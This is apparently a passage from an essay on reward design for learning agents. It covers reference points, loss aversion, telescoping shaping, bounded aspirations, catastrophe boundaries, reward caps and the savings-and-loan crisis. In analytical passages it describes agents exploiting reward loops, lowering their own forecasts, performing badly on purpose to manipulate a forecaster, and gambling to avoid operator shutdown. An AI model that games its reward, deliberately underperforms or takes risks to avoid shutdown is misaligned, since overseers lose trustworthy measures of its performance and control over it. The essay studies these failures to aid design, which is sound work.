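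Suppose an agent is rewarded for stacking blocks, and each change in the stack's height is scored separately. A gain of x blocks earns √x, and a loss of x blocks subtracts 2√x. The agent adds 36 blocks one at a time and earns 1 for each. Then it knocks the stack over, which counts as a single loss of 36 and subtracts 12. The agent ends with a net reward of 24 and no stack, and it can repeat the cycle.

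The table gives the total reward for going up and coming back down to the same point.

| Round trip | Square root, λ = 2 | Exponent of 0.88, λ = 2.25 | Straight lines, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 36 in one step, down in one | −6 | −29.3 | −36 |
| Up 36 in steps of 1, down in one | +24 | −16.7 | −36 |
| Up 1,000 in steps of 1, down in one | +937 | +17.8 | −1,000 |

For N equal steps up and one fall, the loop pays if

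N > λ^(1/(1 − a)).

With the square root and λ = 2, the agent makes a profit if it takes more than 4 steps. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, it needs more than 860, whatever the distance travelled. An agent that can divide a rise of 36 into 1,000 small steps therefore still makes a profit, so realistic parameters give less protection the more finely an agent can act.

Resetting also makes the agent accept some fair bets in which it usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. If it wins 1 with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, the bet is fair when L = (1 − q)/q. The agent accepts when L is greater than λL^a, which is the condition for the loop with L in place of N. The square-root agent therefore accepts when the chance of losing is below 1 in 5. With the exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the chance has to be below about 1 in 860. The thresholds are the same as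 the loop's because repeating the bet, like going around the loop, produces on average many small gains followed by one large loss.

In the square-root version, the agent accepts bets that are worse than fair. For a 99% chance of winning 1, it will accept a 1% chance of losing up to 2,450, nearly 25 times the fair amount of 99. With the milder parameters, it accepts a loss of up to 74, which is less than the fair amount. A designer who tested the milder agent only on losses with a chance of 1% or more would think it was careful.

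Ordinary investments cause a different problem. Suppose the agent can pay 36 now and receive 50 later. If the 50 arrives all at once, the square-root agent scores the deal at −12 + 7.07 = −4.93 and declines it, despite the profit of 14. If the agent gets back only 30, in 30 instalments of 1, it scores the deal at −12 + 30 = 18 and accepts it, despite the loss of 6.

One way to close the loop is to use rewards that telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel when they are added up. Ng, Harada and Russell described a method of this kind in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to the reward for every move

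γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, any path that returns to its starting point adds exactly zero. If the potential is the square root of wealth, moving from 64 to 100 earns 2 however the agent divides the journey, and falling back costs 2. This is the same kind of term that leaves an observer unable to infer a unique reward function from behaviour, because it doesn't change which plans are best.

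Telescoping has a drawback too. If these terms are the whole reward, the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. With the square root of wealth as the potential, the agent again maximises the square root of its final wealth and will stake up to 3.51 on the long shot. A designer who wants telescoping can't keep both the reset and the S-shaped curve. Straight lines with λ = 2 also prevent profitable loops, as the table shows, and make the agent refuse fair bets with rare large losses. But the agent then avoids harmless fluctuations and won't invest 36 unless it gets back more than 72.

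Another solution is to keep the value function out of learning. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi have their simulated humans learn from unaltered rewards and apply prospect theory only when choosing between actions. Because the value function always rises with the outcome, such an agent ranks guaranteed outcomes by their true totals, and a round trip that gains nothing has no appeal. Its attitude to uncertain outcomes still depends on its reference point, so after a loss it can still choose a long shot with a lower expected reward than a safer option.

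### The agent's own forecast

Many learning methods already predict future reward, so a forecast seems a natural reference point for a learning agent. Using one makes the agent's appetite for long shots depend on how accurate its forecasts are, and it gives the agent a reason to make them less accurate.

An agent that can influence its own forecasts will learn to lower them if the reward measures outcomes relative to those forecasts. An agent that keeps its 64 scores −12 if it had forecast 100, 0 if it had forecast 64, and 8 if it had forecast 0, though its wealth is the same in each case. With a forecast of 0 it will stake 3.51, slightly less than the fair price, so the lower forecast doesn't make it reckless. But the agent loses the accurate forecast it needs for planning, and the designer can no longer judge from the score how well the agent is doing.

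The designer could give the forecasting to a separate system that is rewarded only for accuracy. But an accurate forecaster will lower its forecasts for an agent that has started to perform badly. The agent could then perform badly on purpose, wait for the forecasts to drop, and improve in small steps. If the value function is curved, this recreates the loop from the previous design.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) makes a detailed proposal for rewards based on forecasts. The agent chooses its own goals by the prediction errors it expects them to produce. A prediction error is the reward just received, plus the discounted forecast for the next state, minus the forecast for the current one. An agent that pursues positive errors looks for goals that will turn out better than it now believes, and loses interest once it has learned to reach them. In Gershman's maze example, an agent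 that maximises ordinary reward would stay at the end of the maze forever if it kept receiving reward there.

These errors telescope, so their discounted sum is the true value of the agent's plan minus its initial forecast. That forecast is a constant, so the agent pays the fair 4 for the long shot. But this works only if the forecasts stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent forecasts 100 for the next state but lowers that to 90 on arrival. The 100 has already counted in its favour and only 90 counts against it, so the agent has gained 10 by lowering the forecast.

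Gershman lists resistance to self-deception among the requirements for a good objective and argues that this one meets it. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect those rewards, and its prediction errors would vanish. An agent that kept its errors large by learning slowly would collect less reward. The second argument holds only if the agent also values reward itself, so it matters that Gershman offers a version that combines reward with prediction error. If the weight on reward is close to zero, the agent benefits from deliberately keeping its expectations low.

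An agent whose forecast is too high also does best to avoid information, because it expects its future errors to be negative. Gershman uses this to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. An artificial agent that still forecast 100 after falling to 64 would have a similar reason not to read its accounts. The proposal is still theoretical, and the paper describes the framework as not yet fully developed into a practical algorithm.

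*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines an agent's happiness relative to its own estimate of future reward, so a free drink can please someone who has just received bad news about everything else. A designer could monitor this measure without rewarding the agent for it, which would avoid giving the agent an incentive to lower its estimate.

### A bounded target

In all the designs so far, the agent tries to get as much value as possible. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues instead ask the agent to keep its expected total within a given range, which they call an aspiration. They aim to avoid the extreme behaviour that can result from maximising a badly specified reward.

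An aspiration applies to the average over all possible outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts it as events unfold so that the agent can always meet it. A threshold on the final outcome would instead lead the agent to stake all 64 on its last chance of reaching 100.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent suffers a setback. After a good result, it could choose plans with expected final wealth anywhere from 90 to 110. After a bad one, the range is 54 to 74. Before the toss, expected final wealth can therefore be anywhere from 72 to 92, and the designer sets an aspiration of 80 to 84, in the middle. The method keeps the centre of the aspiration at the same relative position within the possible range, so after the bad result the agent aims for 62 to 66. It doesn't try to recover the difference, because a correspondingly higher aspiration after the good result balances it. If the shifted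 aspiration doesn't fit inside the range that is still possible, the algorithm shrinks it.

The reference point thus falls with the agent's prospects immediately, with no adaptation rate. The agent has no urge to gamble for resurrection, but the target doesn't make it avoid gambling either. With wealth of 64 and an aspiration of 62 to 66, it may stake up to 6.22 on the usual long shot, because staking that much still leaves its expected wealth at 62. It may also stake everything on a 64% chance of 100. Both that gamble and the fair long shot leave its expected wealth at 64, but the standard deviation of its final wealth is 12 with the fair long shot and 48 with the larger gamble.

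A bounded target can even prevent an agent from always taking an excellent bet. If the stake for the long shot were only 1, taking it would raise expected wealth to 66.7, which is above the range. The agent could then take the bet at most 74% of the time, unless it offset the bet with something worse. Dima and colleagues describe this kind of mixing, in which the agent combines a freely chosen action with one that counteracts it.

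They suggest further criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the target, including low variance and low "disordering potential", which is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned or wanted to. They advise against minimising any of these outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation, and prefer to let the criteria influence a partly random choice.

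The target can also cover several quantities at once, including the probability of an event. A designer could require expected wealth of 62 to 66 and at most a 5% chance of ending below 50. This rules out staking everything while still allowing the fair long shot, which never leaves the agent with less than 60. But the 5% limit, like the wealth target, applies to an average over everything that could happen. A plan could meet it and still carry a 50% chance of ending below 50 after a setback that happens one time in ten, so the designer should also check what the agent may do after a setback.

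The main algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, including its probabilities, and works only where the agent cannot return to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results with learned estimates, and only for a single quantity. Their experiments measured how quickly the algorithm finds the plans it needs on random decision trees, and did not examine how much risk the agents took.

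### Why a moving reference point can help a learner

Given these costs, a designer might wonder why an agent should have a reference point at all. One answer is that it can help the agent learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained simulated agents with a reward made of three weighted parts:

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ).

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The agents had to find food on a grid, and Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights that led the agents to collect the most food.

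On a small grid where the food stayed in one place, agents that compared their reward only with an aspiration collected 2,097 units on average, while agents with the ordinary reward collected 1,322. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the aspiration-only agents averaged 2,669 and the ordinary agents averaged 840. Agents that used both an aspiration and their expectations did best with the moving food, averaging 2,846.

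The aspiration encourages exploration by lowering the agent's estimates for empty squares. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 scores −0.95 on a square without food. Its estimate for every unvisited square starts at zero, which is higher, so it explores. With the ordinary reward, visited and unvisited squares both have estimates of zero, and the agent wanders at random.

Since the aspiration is a constant subtracted from every reward, it shouldn't change which plan is best in a task without an end. It can help or harm the agent only by changing how it learns. On a larger grid, where the food was harder to find and eating it sent the agent somewhere else, some agents with an aspiration developed what Dubey and colleagues call an aversion to food. They had been dissatisfied on the starting squares so often that they took needless detours to avoid being sent back. Adding expectations to the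 reward prevented this, as did lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through a simpler version of the task. Too low an aspiration was also harmful, because an agent with an aspiration of −0.1, for example, is content on an empty square and may never look for food.

The expectation term makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards. Rearranging the learning rule shows that, once the estimates have settled, subtracting w₂ × Q affects the agent's plans in the same way as dividing its discount factor by 1 + w₂. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1, the agent acts as if the factor were 0.495, so a reward 12 steps away counts for about 0.02% of its size instead of 89%. This helps an agent forget a food source that has disappeared, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that had to plan ahead.

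A fixed aspiration can also become outdated when payoffs change. Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten options whose average payoffs drifted constantly. Agents with a fixed aspiration collected less than those with the ordinary reward (30,880 against 32,220). Agents whose aspiration rose at every step collected the most (34,609), but they became increasingly dissatisfied by their own measure.

None of this would make the agents gamble after a loss the way prospect theory predicts, because the three-part reward is linear in r. The experiments couldn't have shown a preference for risk among the ten options anyway, since every option in the stationary tasks was equally variable.

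Evolution may have favoured a moving reference point for another reason. As Dubey and colleagues describe it, Rayo and Becker argued in 2007 that a moving reference point follows from two limits on happiness. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, and people can't tell apart two levels that are very close. Suppose someone can distinguish only ten levels. If those levels cover every amount of wealth from 0 to 1,000, the person can't reliably tell 64 from 100. If the scale shifts to cover 50 to 110, each level spans 6 units, and the difference is obvious. A scale that moves with a person's current circumstances therefore helps them distinguish between the outcomes they have to choose from.

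A scale that has a lower limit and is steep around the reference point must flatten out somewhere below that point, which creates a convex loss region. A reward function can usually have a wider range and finer distinctions than a feeling, so its designer has less need to accept this convexity in exchange for steepness around the reference point.

### What tests of prospect-theoretic agents have measured

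Some researchers build prospect theory into artificial agents to make them behave like people, including in their appetite for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) uses prospect theory to evaluate an agent's costs, and reports that in two simulated environments the resulting behaviour was closer than a standard learning agent's to what would be expected of a human user. A designer who wants to prevent gambling for resurrection has the opposite aim, so behaving like a person is not evidence that the agent meets it.

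Lepel and Barakat come closer to testing risk-taking over losses. Their agents chose between a certain loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. The gamble lost more on average, but the agent trained with prospect theory learned to take it, while an agent trained to maximise average reward and one trained to be risk-averse both chose the certain loss. When the same amounts were gains, the prospect-theoretic agent chose the certain gain.

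The result depends on an exponent of 0.6, much lower than Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88. Without probability weighting, and with the study's λ of 2.5, the certain loss has a value of −3.79 and the gamble −3.28, so curvature alone makes the agent prefer the gamble. With an exponent of 0.88, the values are −4.60 and −5.15, and the agent should take the certain loss. The preference switches at an exponent of about 0.76.

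The agent in that test had lost nothing before it chose, so it was in the loss domain because of the options it was offered. In another test, Lepel and Barakat trained agents to trade Bitcoin and varied the reference point. Lower reference points produced higher scores, as the formula implies, because more outcomes count as gains. That comparison doesn't show whether the agents traded more aggressively after losing money. In all the simulations, the agents saw at most the current state and one past state, so they may have had little information about how far behind they were.

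Waldner and colleagues used moving reference points in simulations with several agents. For some agents, the reference point moved 5% of the way towards their latest payoff each round, which would halve its distance from a steady payoff in about 14 rounds. For others, it followed their opponent's payoffs. The agents observed which of five levels their reference point was in, because an agent whose values depend on a moving reference point needs to know where it is.

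In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, almost all pairs learned to defect. One learner whose reference point followed its opponent's payoffs still cooperated about 10% of the time against a fully informed player. Waldner and colleagues could not explain why, though the learner's reference point was unusually high. The game measures cooperation and has no long shot for a learner to overvalue.

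The slot-machine experiments on language models measured betting after losses, but those models had not learned from rewards with a chosen reference point. A direct test would train agents under each design, give them the two histories suggested earlier for language models (a fall from 100 to 64, or a start at 64), and measure the largest stake each would accept. If the reward applies the square-root function to the final outcome, measured from starting wealth, that stake should be 8.44 for agents that fell to 64 and 0.11 for agents that started there. With straight-line losses, the agents that fell should stake up to 4, and if the reference point resets at every step, both groups should stake up to 0.11. A second test should offer the same agents a likely small gain with a rare large loss, since an agent that passed the first test because of its resets could still fail this one.

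## Long shots that survive a well-chosen reference point

Making the reward linear in losses removes its convex loss region. The agent may still overvalue long shots after a setback, because it cares about what it can do later as well as about its next reward.

The reward is the score for a single step. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. To compare two actions, the agent adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to. The designer writes the reward function, but the value also depends on the environment, including anything that can end the agent's run.

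Suppose the agent with 64 gains or loses one unit of reward for each unit of wealth it gains or loses. Its operator will shut it down tomorrow unless it has 100, and staying in operation would be worth another 40. Staying in operation then has the same effect as the bonus of 40 for reaching a goal, although nobody put a bonus in the agent's reward. The agent will stake up to 8.44 on the usual long shot, as much as the square-root agent that measures from 100.

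### Risk-neutral agents close to a catastrophe

Chen studies this effect in agents with linear rewards and no reference point. The agent's position is a whole number S, and its reward at each step is the change in S. If S falls to zero or below, the run ends with a fixed value V_cat, which could stand for bankruptcy or death. Above zero, the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a known amount Δs, and a risky one, which adds Δw with probability p and otherwise changes S by Δl, a negative number. With a discount factor of β, the Bellman equation is

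V(S) = max{ Δs + βV(S + Δs), p[Δw + βV(S + Δw)] + (1 − p)[Δl + βV(S + Δl)] }.

In a growth environment, both actions improve the agent's position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In a decline environment, both make it worse, and the risky one does more damage. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore gamble in growth and play safe in decline. Close to catastrophe, the best policy is the reverse. These are Chen's main examples, both with β = 0.95:

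| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | 65% chance of +24, otherwise −30 | 40% chance of +30, otherwise −50 |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of catastrophe | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best policy near catastrophe | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

In growth, when the agent is within 30 of zero, losing the risky bet would end the run and forfeit everything it could have earned later. It does better to collect 1 at a time until it can survive a loss. The value function is convex in this range because each step brings the lucrative bet one discounted step closer. The agent refuses the risky bet here, but it would accept a small fair side bet that couldn't take it to zero or out of the range. So the value function can be convex even after the designer has removed convexity from the reward.

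In decline, playing safe only delays ruin. An agent at 10 that plays safe loses 16 and hits catastrophe at once, for a value of −95,016. If it gambles, it has a 40% chance of reaching 40, from where even safe play takes three more steps to reach catastrophe. That makes the gamble worth at least −89,616. The gamble's immediate reward is on average 2 lower than the safe action's, but postponing the penalty is worth far more than that. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect and found it in all 69 decline configurations tested, with the gamble always preferred in the states nearest catastrophe.

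Chen finds that in decline the value function is a concave staircase across the states where the agent can still act, so convexity there doesn't explain this gamble. But every loss that ends the run leads to the same −100,000, so losing 50 is hardly worse than losing 16. The value function is flat at and below zero and jumps by more than 10,000 just above it. This affects the agent's choice in the same way as a convex loss region, and a designer who looked for convexity only above zero would miss it.

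The gamble also depends on discounting. Without it, the agent would eventually incur the same 100,000 penalty either way, and in this example it would play safe in all 16 states. A larger penalty can also make the agent more willing to gamble, which may surprise a designer. If the penalty were 100 instead of 100,000, the agent at 10 would play safe. It gambles only when the penalty exceeds about 357, because a smaller penalty isn't worth taking a bad bet to postpone.

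Chen also checked whether an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the rules. A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, practised for 500,000 runs in each environment. Its learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline. The safe zone and the gambling zone also both emerged from learning, which matters more because two value functions can correlate closely and still disagree about the best action. Both zones remained when the outcomes included random noise of up to half the size of the risky loss.

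Catastrophe produces something like loss aversion as well. Chen divides the fall in value after a risky loss by the rise after a risky win. Far from catastrophe in growth, this ratio settles at

(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

Here r is the size of the loss relative to the win, and z is the solution between 0 and 1. In the growth example the ratio is about 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of λ. Even with wins and losses of equal size, it would be 2.14. But the agent doesn't behave as if it were loss-averse, since it takes the risky action everywhere beyond the safe zone. The ratio compares two changes in value that both shrink towards zero as the agent gets further from catastrophe.

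Chen claims only that an absorbing catastrophe, one the agent can never leave, is enough to produce these patterns. Chen doesn't offer them as an explanation of human behaviour, and leaves out framing and probability weighting. The model has one dimension, two actions, one boundary and known probabilities, so the 69 out of 69 result applies to a family of simple environments and doesn't show how often a complex agent would meet the same conditions.

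### Penalties with a cap

An agent can also gamble because its penalties stop growing. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the agent's loss from 100, but stays constant once the loss reaches 36. An agent at 64 already has the full penalty, so it can stake all 64 on a one-in-a-million chance of winning 36 without lowering its score in any outcome.

A slightly higher cap has the same effect on better bets. With the cap at c, the agent can lose at most c − 36 more from a failed gamble, while a one-in-ten chance of winning 36 is worth 3.6. The agent stakes everything if 0.9 × (c − 36) is less than 3.6, which is true for any cap below 40. Above 40, it stakes no more than the fair stake of 4. A designer who tested the agent only at 100 might never notice the difference.

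Designers of reinforcement learning agents often cap rewards, clipping each one to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues warn in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that clipping changes the original problem and can make the best policy unattainable. For example, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, but learned to hunt ghosts once its designers replaced clipping with another way of stabilising learning.

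Clipping every step to that range wouldn't make the agent in the running example take the usual long shot. A win of 36 would count as 1 and the loss of any stake of 1 or more as −1, so the agent would refuse the bet even at a quarter of the fair price. But it would accept a 51% chance of winning 1 against a 49% chance of losing all 64. The gambles a cap encourages depend on whether it applies to each step or to the total, and on whether it limits gains as well as losses.

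A cap can arise without anyone choosing one, if the agent's run ends when its resources do. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give an agent a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops, and any further loss falls on whoever employed it. They split the value of an action into two terms:

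- The average immediate reward, with no loss counted beyond the remaining budget, encourages risk.
- The value of continuing, which the agent receives only if it survives, encourages caution when there are good rewards still to earn.

In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an assistant has one answer left to give, and the user's remaining patience is worth 10. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. An extremely detailed one has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better on average, at 7 against 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the remaining 10, so it values the moderate answer at 8 and the extreme one at 9, and picks the extreme one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change these values. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make an alternative more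 rewarding instead, and that this is certain to work only if the alternative can't lead to any of the same outcomes.

The paper also reports a simple game played by five language models, all long since superseded. A player with $1 repeatedly chooses between a certain $1 and a fair coin flip to win or lose $10, and stops when the money runs out. If the player owes nothing after going broke, the best first move is to flip when there are three rounds and to take the dollar when there are ten. The three models built for reasoning followed that pattern, but took the dollar in the short game when told to answer quickly. The other two always took the dollar. The paper presents this as an illustration, without statistical tests. The prompt didn't say that debts would be forgiven. If they counted, taking the dollar every round in the short game would leave the player with $4, while flipping first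 would leave $2 on average, so the reasoning models' choice to flip was right only if debts were forgiven.

### Lenders with nothing left to lose

Insolvent savings and loan institutions were in much the same position in the 1980s. One with assets of 64 might owe its depositors 100. If the regulator closes it, the deposit insurer pays 36 and the owners get nothing. If the owners instead stake everything on a one-in-ten chance of having 110, they gain 1 on average. But the bet returns an average of only 11 on a stake of 64, and it raises the insurer's expected bill from 36 to 90.

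The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* how regulators left many insolvent savings and loans open. At the end of 1982, 415 were insolvent, with assets of $220 billion. Closing them early in 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but their insurance fund held only $6.3 billion. Regulators relaxed the capital rules instead, and insolvent lenders grew along with the rest of the industry. Empire Savings, an aggressive Texas lender, grew from about $13 million in assets to over $300 million in two years, largely by offering high interest on big deposits, and failed in 1984. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion.

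Gambling by insolvent owners accounts for only part of the increase. The FDIC also describes fraud, inexperienced managers, weak supervision and a collapse in property prices. Its account may help explain why Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz found distressed banks becoming more cautious in some of the same years. Bank regulators used their powers to limit banks' growth and raise their capital, while the savings and loan regulator had a small, poorly paid staff and let weak institutions expand. Limited liability gives owners a reason to gamble, but they can do so only if regulators let them.

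### Telling the causes apart

An agent can therefore stake too much on the same long shot because of its reference point, a cap or the way a run ends. The designer can test for each cause by moving the reference point, removing the cap, or changing what follows termination. The table gives the largest acceptable stake for the usual long shot after each change. The capped agent and the one facing shutdown weigh gains and losses equally.

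| Agent with 64 | As built | Reference point moved to 64 | Cap removed | Run continues whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root losses measured from 100 | 8.44 | 0.11 | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| Straight-line losses from 100, capped at 36 | 64 | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Straight-line losses, shut down below 100 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 4 |

When moving the reference point, the designer must keep the cap at the same level of wealth. If the cap moved too, letting the agent lose another 36 before it applied, the capped agent would stop gambling and the designer would blame the wrong cause. A learning agent also needs retraining after each change, because it acts on values it learned under the old rules.

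Two causes can operate together. In the coin game, either making the player repay its debts or extending the game to ten rounds stops the gamble. A positive result on one test doesn't rule out a second cause, so all three tests are worth running.

Designers of driving simulators can choose whether a crash terminates the run. *ReBound* (2026) explains that in ordinary Q-learning, if a collision ends the run, the learned value of the action that caused it includes only the immediate reward. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) instead carry on after a crash and lose 0.75 for each one. An agent that crashes three times loses 2.25 in collision penalties, whereas it would lose only 0.75 if the first crash ended the run.

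The designer can also keep the ending and change its value. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) varies a simulated agent's penalty for dying. With a penalty of zero, death is as acceptable as any other state. With a penalty of about 1,382, which matches the rest of the model, the agent becomes strongly risk-averse and survives far longer, though it explores much less. In Chen's decline example, however, a larger penalty makes the agent gamble. The direction of the change depends on whether the agent can avoid the ending or only delay it, so the test should check for any change in behaviour.

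Uncapping a penalty also carries a risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a learner that drives badly and faces a heavy collision penalty may correctly conclude that it should not drive, and stop moving. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the agent improves. It also calculates the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying put would have the same expected return under a reward function, then compares the result with the records of drunk drivers and of 16- and 17-year-olds. A designer could do the same for long shots by finding the worst odds at which the reward function still favours taking one, and asking whether a sensible person would accept those odds.

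### When the gamble is the best policy

Some of these gambles are good decisions. *Risk taking by entrepreneurs* (Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina, 2003) models risk-averse business owners who invest only their own money, bear their own losses and can always leave for another occupation. Every project has the same average return and some are completely safe, yet owners near the point of leaving choose risky ones. With a little more money, they would do better to keep the business, and with a little less, they would do better to leave. They therefore prefer a gamble that will move them clearly to one side or the other over staying in between, and the option to leave makes failure tolerable. The published version, Vereshchagina and Hopenhayn's *Risk Taking by Entrepreneurs* (2009), adds that impatience strengthens the incentive to gamble.

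The savings and loan owners made a similar calculation with other people's money, so their gamble made sense for them but was bad for the insurer. Capping an agent's penalty is a mistake for the same reason if the real damage can exceed the cap. If the damage does stop there, the cap is accurate and the agent should gamble, like a football team that is a goal down in the last minute and loses nothing by conceding another.

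Chen's declining agent is harder to judge. If ruin is certain and delaying it really is better, gambling is the agent's best policy. But designers often choose a discount factor to make learning easier, and an agent that gambles only because of that choice is trying to delay ruin when nobody wanted the delay.

Even when gambling is the best available policy, the designer may be able to add a better one. Suppose the declining agent could also shut down safely, with a value of −80,000. At 10 it would shut down, because gambling would be worth only about −84,500. Raising the catastrophe penalty without adding that option would leave it gambling. The FDIC recommends closing insolvent insured lenders promptly, which takes the decision away from owners who have nothing left to lose.
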